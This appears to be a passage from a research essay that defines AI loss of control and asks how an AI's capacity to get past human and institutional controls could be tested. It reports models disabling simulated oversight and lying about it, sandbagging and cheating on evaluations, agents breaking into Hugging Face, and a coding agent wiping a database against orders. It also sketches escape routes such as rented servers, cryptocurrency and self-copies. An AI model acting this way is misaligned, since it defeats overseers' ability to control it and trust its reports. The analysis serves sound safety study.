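Human controls need a working mechanism and a person able to use it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separate control from instruction for this reason. Instruction means conveying to a system what it should do. Control is people's ability to keep or regain command of a situation, for example by shutting down, repairing or dismantling the system, when they can no longer understand or instruct it in the usual way. Unplugging a machine could count as an instruction, but it can override all the others. They add that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are not easy to shut down by legitimate means.

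A system with a working off switch can still escape control by shaping the judgement of the person who holds the switch. Computer scientists call an agent corrigible if it is disposed to follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) mathematically define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. By this standard, a system that always stopped on command but had misled its overseer about whether to give the command would not be under proper control.

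Institutional controls mostly work on people. A regulator can fine a company, whose managers then change the model or switch it off, but it cannot fine or imprison the model itself. The law therefore depends on people being able to control the system. If the managers can no longer stop it, a court order to do so will have no effect. But human control can remain intact when institutional control fails, as when a system obeys an owner who is beyond the reach of the law.

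Institutions also respond slowly, and sometimes not at all. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a government trial of software for detecting tax fraud. The model flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for tracking the warnings or acting on them. In the formula above, this case combines a high chance of noticing with a low chance of withdrawal.

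Their larger argument is about the balance between state and society. They borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheap surveillance and automated enforcement could produce what they call a despotic Leviathan, a state that its citizens can no longer check. Companies and other groups with their own AGI could instead outgrow the state's power to govern them, leaving an absent Leviathan.

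Bullock and colleagues expect the change to come at three levels of government. At the lowest level, AI takes over decisions that now depend on an official's discretion, such as whether to inspect a firm. At the middle level, whole agencies may then reorganise around automated systems, leaving fewer officials able to notice or refuse a bad order. At the top level, AI changes how citizens' wishes reach the people who govern. They recommend designs that keep meaningful human oversight within automated agencies, along with privacy-enhancing technology and new forms of citizen participation.

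This is a theoretical argument, and nobody can test it until such systems exist. It also describes institutions failing without any machine circumventing them. In the despotic case, the AI does what the government tells it, and the citizens have lost control. The absent Leviathan is closer to the definition, but there too the state may lose to people who use AI rather than to the AI itself. When institutional control fails, the definition should therefore count only cases in which an AI system circumvented the controls.

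Loopholes also make circumvention hard to define. An AI could arrange a company's affairs so that a safety law no longer applied, without breaking any rule. Whether it had circumvented an institutional control depends on whether the control is the text of the law or its purpose. Lawyers have long argued over the same point in tax law.

### Evading control and giving it up

The circumvention condition concerns capability rather than propensity, so it does not depend on how often a system tries to escape, even though this can greatly affect the risk. If the earlier model with three independent safeguards does 1,000 jobs a year and tries to get past its controls in one job out of a thousand, it makes about one attempt a year. Its yearly chance of getting out is then about 0.1%, compared with 63% if it tried on every job. The 63% measures capability, but an insurer would care more about the 0.1%.

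The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, and then made false statements about it, after researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". These results are good evidence that the models have some ability to undermine weak controls, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with an ordinary request.

People can also lose control of AI without the AI evading them, by relying on it for decisions and other important functions until they no longer really direct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, and calls it active when the AI circumvents controls. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A gradual loss of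 this kind could easily be passive.

The same safety report cites early evidence that reliance on AI weakens supervision. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower a few months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Both studies involved narrow tasks, and neither tested whether people could still restrain a powerful system, but they suggest how human oversight could weaken while remaining formally in place.

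Passive loss of control can make active loss easier. Suppose one of the three safeguards is a human reviewer who gets used to approving what the system proposes and now stops 60% of attempts instead of 90%. The chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises from 63% to 98%. The system could then meet a strict threshold that it missed last year, without having improved.

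### What "autonomously" excludes

The word "autonomously" excludes both ordinary crime and the theft of a model from the definition. If an accountant uses an AI model to hide income from the tax authorities, the accountant has evaded the law, and the authorities have a person to investigate and punish. Without that word, any program useful to a competent criminal might count as able to circumvent institutional controls.

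Harder cases arise when a person only starts the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that somebody might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control because they are malicious, believe AI should be freer, or are emotionally attached to it. If an owner orders a system to break free and it does everything else itself, it is not obvious whether the system has acted autonomously. I think this should depend on who finds and carries out the way around the controls, because the condition is about the system's ability to escape, which an order doesn't provide.

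Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access or permissions. A user deceived this way has helped in a sense, but without knowing what the help was for, so the circumvention is still the system's own work. If a willing accomplice supplies a skill that the system lacks, however, the two have the ability together, and the system may not have it alone.

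### Prepotent AI and related definitions

Among writers who have tried to define dangerous AI without the term AGI, Critch and Krueger come closest to making escape itself the definition. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humanity could not stop the change. By this they mean that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Altering its course does not count as stopping it.

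This wording settles which controls to consider by measuring the system against everything humanity could do, so the result no longer depends on which company runs the system. But the bar is very high, because people rarely agree unanimously. A system might defeat every real government, each acting alone and suspicious of the others, and still not be prepotent if a united humanity could have stopped it. Critch and Krueger treat coordination failures as a separate danger, not as part of prepotence.

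A prepotent system does not have to be generally intelligent. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. For the same reason, Critch and Krueger avoid the concept of superintelligence. They argue that scientific and engineering ability beyond humanity's collective efforts, very fast replication, or great skill at social manipulation might each be enough to make a system prepotent. A narrow system of this kind would fail the performance condition, so the combined definition of AGI would exclude it even if nobody could stop it.

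A system can also become prepotent after deployment. In one of their scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key cognitive ability. A second group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. Neither group intended to build a prepotent system, and a check at deployment would have found that the system was not prepotent.

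*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a kind of system that might try to escape human control, without making escape part of the definition. These "APS" systems have advanced capabilities, plan as agents and are strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It plans as an agent if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if it can work out the effects of gaining or keeping power about as well as people can. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense but is not strategically aware, because it models only a Go board.

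An APS system need not be AGI, because it needs advanced capability in only "some set of tasks". Carlsmith acknowledges that the threshold is imprecise, since the power a skill brings can change dramatically with society and technology. Superb hacking, for example, is worth less once defenders have equally good AI. Because his standard includes the words "in today's world", it depends on the surrounding world as well as on the system. He includes planning and awareness because they separate this danger from an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

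Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. Autonomy here means working without needing help or oversight in everything the system does, not only escaping control. Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

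Aguirre expects AGI to escape human control, and argues that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. Loss of control is therefore a predicted result of the three properties, and someone could accept the definition but reject the prediction. Unpredictability alone is not enough to support the argument, because anybody can shut down a strong chess program even though nobody can predict its next move.

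The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as an event in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A system can therefore satisfy the circumvention condition for years without any loss of control. An earlier edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count, which the 2026 wording resolves by including such cases.

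| Work | What it defines | Ability required | Controls it must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Prepotent AI | Whatever is enough to be unstoppable | Anything humanity could do together |
| Carlsmith | APS systems | Beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, plus planning and strategic awareness | None |
| Aguirre | Full AGI | Top expert level at nearly all cognitive tasks, without help | None |
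| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control | No fixed level | Everyone's, with recovery extremely costly or impossible |

Researchers still dispute how severe and lasting the loss must be. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment.

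One of their examples is an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident could count as loss of control under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to people's ability to reliably direct a model, but not under the safety report's definition, because people easily regained control.

In early 2026 the safety report described existing systems as showing early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described control-undermining capabilities and behaviour as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. Neither document gives regulators a threshold. Carlsmith wrote that he had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both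 necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger, and doubted that one existed.

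## Whether a system that outperforms humans could escape their control

If any system that outperformed humans in every strategic domain could also escape their control, a definition that joined the two conditions would not need a separate threshold for escape. The argument that any such system could escape has three steps.

1. Keeping control of an AI system is partly a strategic contest between the system and the people who control it.
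2. A system that outperforms humans in all strategic domains wins such contests.
3. Therefore, such a system could escape human control if it tried.

Writers who expect a catastrophe usually add two more.

4. Such a system would probably try, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. Therefore, people would probably lose control of it.

The definition needs only the first three, because the circumvention condition concerns what a system can do. Whether machines would seek power is a separate question, though most of the mathematical work is on that question.

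### Is control a contest?

Software on a locked server, with no network connection and nobody reading its output, cannot compete with anyone, however clever it is, because it cannot affect the outcome. In the discussion under *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post about which AI abilities threaten humanity, the author gives the extreme case of an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation, which has no strategic power at all because it cannot affect the world outside.

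People build AI systems to use them, and a system can influence people who act on its answers. If it can run programs or spend money, it has other ways to affect the world. Most systems in use can therefore affect the world, and the more useful a system is, the more ways it has to do so.

Even so, keeping control of a system depends only partly on outperforming it. Cutting the power to a machine stops its software, however capable, provided that somebody decides to cut the power and the software runs nowhere else. Strategic skill helps a system when a control depends on human judgement or has a flaw that the system can find.

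### Does the better strategist win?

The case for the second premise often starts with apes. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humanity's fate could come to depend in the same way on machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. He also points out that humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move. Gorillas did not design the first humans, choose what they would learn or decide where to keep them.

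Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to let an AI achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without achieving domination, for example by destroying both civilisation and itself.

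A system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could certainly escape, since it couldn't dominate the world while under someone else's control. But a system could also escape with much less power, for example by hiding a copy of itself on a rented server, even if it never gained any influence over its operators. The argument therefore requires only that the system have an advantage over the particular people guarding it.

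*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for a more relevant threshold, "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and making plans that span years and adapt as events change. The author argues that existential risk from AI agents will arrive no sooner than agents that match humans at these skills, and probably soon afterwards. From then on, people would be safe only if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests or people could keep enforcing limits on what the agents could do.

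This threshold fixes one weakness in the second premise, which is that a system able to beat each guard individually might still lose to the whole security department. The threshold also takes an agent's resources into account. When a commenter objected that an agent on his laptop, with little money, would hardly defeat humanity, the author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman. It would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. That answers the objection, but it makes the second premise true almost by definition, because an agent that can outmanoeuvre the best human organisations with the resources it has will usually be able to outmanoeuvre its guards. The difficult question is how an agent with superb skills but few resources could reach that position.

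### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that societies should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, think that a focus on intelligence hides this question. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they write that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model might rewrite itself to be twice as good at planning and still have no password, budget or legal authority.

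Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay includes a diagram of two views of how capability leads to loss of control. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence assume that a more capable model is more powerful, or is bound to become so, and therefore focus on preventing loss of control after that point. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, through the institutions and rules that determine whether a capable system gains power.

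The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used a joke about size to answer doubts about comparing intelligence. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Likewise, it may be impossible to rank Mozart against Einstein, but both are clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a good reply to the claim that superior intelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that superior intelligence brings power, which may also depend on other resources.

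Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any system will fit the second premise's description. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think a good team can already extract nearly all the information useful for a forecast, so extra computation helps much less than it does in chess. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savannah took human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human abilities come more from tools than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools.

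If the guards have good AI of their own, the system has to outperform people with AI, a standard that rises as AI improves. A commenter on the forum post suggested that people might therefore stay ahead of any single system. The post's author accepted that this was possible but did not rely on it, since an AI could adopt most of the same improvements, though not brain implants. The guards' AI would also have to be trustworthy.

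### Hardware, money and law

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller argues that physical and economic limits prevent intelligence from leading to domination. A model needs chips, electricity and cooling, which somebody has to supply and pay for, however fast the model thinks.

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) describes how a system might get around such limits. It could open a cryptocurrency wallet, earn money, and rent servers to run copies of itself. It could also persuade or hire people to do what it couldn't do alone. Once one copy learned a skill, the others could have it too, which no human organisation can match. Such a system would not have to build a power station, because it could buy electricity from an existing one.

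These replies show that an AI can use the physical economy without owning it. But AI Frontiers describes an AGI that someone has already released or leaked, perhaps after removing its safeguards. Removing them from Meta's Llama 2 model cost about $200 in server fees. Copies on rented servers can't be used to prove that a contained system could escape, because it would first have to get a copy out. They more easily explain how an escaped system might stay free. Copies help a system escape only if the operator is already running many of them and they can work together.

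Those who own the hardware have other advantages. They can restore an earlier version of the system, test it thousands of times without revealing which situations are staged, and choose which tools it gets and when. Legislators can make it a crime to sell computing power to a runaway system, and courts can freeze the accounts it uses. A system that cannot legally own anything needs a person or company to act for it, which gives investigators someone to question.

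These advantages matter only if owners and legislators use them, and AI Futures Project expects competition to discourage them from doing so. It argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious, and expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. By 2025, according to surveys it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department had also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

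Those figures measure how widely people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan can ignore the answer. AI Frontiers describes a possible later stage in which AI runs companies and makes most of society's important decisions, and no human institution can change course quickly by the time people demand it. The AI would not have to defeat anyone to reach that stage, because people would have given it the resources that Narayanan and Kapoor say it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this possibility, since they write that limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external. The words in brackets make the limits partly a policy choice, which people can reverse.

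A formula that economists use for contests such as lobbying shows how skill and resources might interact. Let k be the system's skill relative to its opponents', a its resources and h theirs. The system's chance of winning is then

ka / (ka + h).

Suppose the humans start with 1,000 units of resources, and one copy of the system has one unit.

| Situation | System's resources | Humans' resources | Chance if equally skilled | Chance if ten times as skilled |
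|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed off | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| One copy with some access | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 copies working together | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 copies, after people hand over half their resources | 600 | 500 | 55% | 92% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why both sides can sound right. Being ten times as skilled as people makes little difference if a system has almost no resources. Once people have handed over enough resources, even a system that is no more skilled than they are is more likely to win. In real contests, extra resources may help less than the formula implies, because one undiscovered flaw in a lock can make the guards' resources irrelevant, and a hundred copies with the same blind spot may be no better than one.

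The second premise, that a system that outperforms humans could escape their control, is false as a general rule. The sealed machine in the Gladstone example plans better than any human but still cannot get out. The premise is plausible for a system that outperforms the organisation guarding it and has enough access to use its skill.

### Would it try?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, including power. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI asked to prove a theorem could do it faster with more computers, and could not do it if somebody switched it off first.

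In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for moving that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

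They define the power an agent has in a state s as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

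Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can instead settle in either of two states, it will choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so ten choices give about 0.91. More options bring more power, without any assumption about what the agent wants.

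The main proof works by swapping rewards. In one example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Under some reward functions, shutting down gives the highest long-run average reward. In any such function, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state in the right-hand room where the agent can stay makes going right at least as good as any other option. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying active, so at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states favour staying active.

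Turner and Tadepalli strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The agent in the example can settle permanently in four states, one of which is shutdown. Across all the ways of assigning the four rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so avoiding it is optimal in at least three-quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

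These theorems cover less than the first paper's title might suggest. They concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. "Most" in the theorems means most rearrangements of the rewards, all weighted equally, although designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

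Later work deals more directly with trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable remains an open empirical question.

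Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that agents will pursue power because it would be useful to them. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to support a prediction of catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

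He objects to the theorems on the grounds that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity, and might matter only once a system already had that aim. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that removing humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Next, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, so designers could keep an agent from causing trouble by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown is no longer counting states, which the theorems' conclusion depends on.

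Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He places a high value on helping an old lady across the road and a very low value on robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Training might likewise make some goals far more likely than others.

The objection about shutdown matters less to escape than to predictions of catastrophe, because an agent that resists shutdown is already trying to get around a human control, whether or not it wants anything more. The objection about rearranged values is harder to answer, because a system's training determines whether it will resist at all. Thorstad's evidence on this point is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused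 and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave over weeks of work with real tools.

Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, a system could still meet the circumvention condition without ever trying to escape.

### Does escape require general intelligence?

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got past access controls by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing passwords. Within about a day it had reached thousands of machines, and it slowed many of them severely because it kept infecting the same ones again. Morris could not stop it. For a while no one controlled the program, even though it could do little besides spread and could not outperform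 humans at tasks such as planning or strategy.

A self-spreading program of this kind is called a worm, and it shows that a system can get around some controls without being AGI. On a strict reading of "autonomously", Morris's worm wouldn't qualify, because he had found the flaws himself and the worm only carried out his plan. But finding flaws doesn't require general intelligence either. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems that could do almost nothing else found and exploited flaws in one another's software without human help. A worm with that ability could find its own way past some controls and still be far from AGI.

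Administrators eventually stopped the Morris worm by disconnecting machines and repairing the flaws it exploited, which the worm could not counter. Beating people who adapt usually takes a wider range of skills, especially if the system must also deceive auditors or survive a police investigation. Even then, the system need not be good at everything. As *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out, an agent that is bad at solving Rubik's Cubes by hand can pay somebody else to solve them. Critch and Krueger go further with their concept of prepotent AI, which no one can stop but which does not have to be generally intelligent at all.

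### Which implications hold

| If a system... | does it follow that it... | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms individual humans in all strategic domains | Could escape? | No. Its guards may work as a team, and it may lack access or resources |
| Outperforms the organisation guarding it, with the resources it actually has | Could escape? | Usually, if it can influence the guards or reach a flaw in the controls |
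| Has a decisive strategic advantage | Could escape? | Yes, because world domination includes freedom from control |
| Could escape | Will try? | No. That depends on its goals and training |
| Could escape from some controls | Is AGI? | No. A worm can do it |

The argument holds only in versions that already include resources and access. Scores in planning, persuasion or hacking are therefore not enough to tell whether a company's model could escape. Finding out requires testing the model against the actual controls, or a good copy of them.

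## How the capacity to circumvent controls could be tested

Testing a model against its real controls is risky because a model that succeeded would have escaped. Most evidence therefore comes from tests of the separate abilities needed to escape, trials in simulated settings, and incidents in which systems got past real controls.

### Component abilities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists abilities that would help a system undermine control, including planning and acting on its own, evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and computing power, carrying out cyber attacks and doing AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI added related "research" categories to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these covered whether a model could conceal its capabilities,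 evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports a positive result for GPT-6 Astra, which met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. This is strong evidence of one component of the capacity to circumvent controls. It doesn't establish that Astra could get out of OpenAI's own systems, because an operator can withhold tools and access, and an escape usually takes several different steps. A system that succeeds at each of four independent steps 90% of the time completes all four only 66% of the time.

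Failing a test of one component rules out only the escape routes that depend on it. A model that is very poor at hacking might still persuade an employee to give it a password. Failure is evidence against escape in general only if every route needs the missing ability, as most would need the ability to carry out a multi-step plan. Even then, the model might do better with more time or better supporting software, so the Singapore contributors want testers to report the exact configuration, environment, instructions and criteria for success. They treat the published experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about components, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

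### Simulated settings

A trial against a copy of the controls tests the components together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an exercise close to a real attempt. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet from research systems cut off from it, break through security boundaries, and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A success would show that those models, with those resources, can circumvent those controls. Engineers would then presumably repair the flaw, and the result would apply only to the controls as they were before the repair.

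Negative results put only a loose upper limit on the chance of success per attempt. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, the figure in the earlier example of three safeguards, takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. A system with a 0.1% chance per attempt would fail all 300 attempts in the shorter test 74% of the time.

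Simulated controls also differ from real ones. A system may escape a simulation through a hole that the real controls don't have, or fail to escape because the simulation leaves out a real weakness, such as a tired night-shift engineer. The Singapore contributors therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 tests of a version of GPT-4o, which reportedly failed to detect how readily it flattered users and affirmed unhealthy behaviour.

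Some evidence about circumvention comes from tests of other abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five cheated by breaking a stated rule or going outside what the task allowed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Cheating can make a model look better at hacking than it is, so a positive result on a component test may be false. But a model that cheats by getting around a restriction has still shown that it can get around that restriction, even if its score is unreliable.

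Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and the AI Security Institute attributed the differences more to training than to raw capability. The rate of cheating is therefore better evidence of how inclined a model is to cheat than of what it could do against stronger controls. The rate is also a minimum because, as the institute acknowledged, the monitor may have missed some cheating.

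### Real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, which Greenblatt (2026) summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The attack shows that existing systems can get past some real human controls without a person finding the way for them. If getting past any control is enough, the agents met the circumvention condition. Nobody has shown that they outperformed people across economic and strategic domains, so they did not meet the joined definition of AGI. Like the Morris worm, they are evidence that a system can satisfy one condition without the other.

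The break-in does not show that the agents could have beaten stronger controls, or stayed free once people tried to stop them. OpenAI said the models had reduced safeguards. The outside investigators did not examine how effective the safeguards were or how far the compromise went. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. That looks more like small-scale instrumental convergence, in which access is a means to a better score, than a wish to be free.

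About 700 agents took part, and the State Department glossary doesn't specify whether a "system" is one agent or all of them working together. The group may be able to do things that no single agent could.

Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level in OpenAI's policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the level below, but an unreleased model carried out most of the activity. The incident alone could hardly settle whether the models had reached the Critical level, because the threshold for cybersecurity requires an ability to attack many well-protected systems, and the break-in affected only two organisations.

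A year without incidents would show much less about whether AI systems can escape than a single break-in does. The systems might have been unable to escape, but they might also have had no reason to try, or have escaped without anyone noticing. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A good log would help, but it could include only the incidents people notice.

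### Systems that hide what they can do

A system that can evade controls may also be able to recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a negative result weaker evidence than a positive one.

Suppose testers initially think a system has a 50% chance of being able to get past its controls, and that a system without this ability never succeeds by luck. A single success would then show that the system has the ability. The strength of a failure as evidence against the ability would depend on how good the test is and how often an able system hides what it can do.

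| How often an able system hides its ability | Chance it is able after a negative result, if the test catches 80% of able systems that try | The same, if the test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 1% |
| Half the time | 38% | 34% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

If systems never hide their ability to circumvent controls, a better test removes nearly all the doubt left after a negative result. If capable systems hide it half the time, a better test hardly helps, and if they always hide it, testers learn nothing from a negative result. Repeating the test doesn't help much either if the system recognises it every time.

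Hiding an ability takes both skill and some tendency to hide it. Because of the skill required, a negative result from a weak model is still good evidence that it lacks the ability. Testers can also learn a lot when an obedient model fails, since it will do its best if told to. They learn less from the failure of a disobedient model, which may not do its best, and this is the kind of model they most need to know about. The circumvention condition concerns only capability, but testers can't interpret a negative result without assuming something about the model's propensities.

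The problem has already affected real tests. The Singapore contributors report that when Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model said it recognised a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. They add that nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests. Asking the model does not help much. In the cheating study that Help Net Security reported, models that had cheated identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

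Testers can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. They can study versions without the training that makes the model refuse requests, give it better tools, or slightly alter its internal weights to bring out abilities it might be suppressing. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In an auditing game, investigators look for something that others have deliberately hidden in a model.

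Combining different kinds of evidence helps too, because a system would have to hide its ability in all of them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring of models at work, and audits in which AI agents look for misbehaviour. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected.

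### No agreed measure

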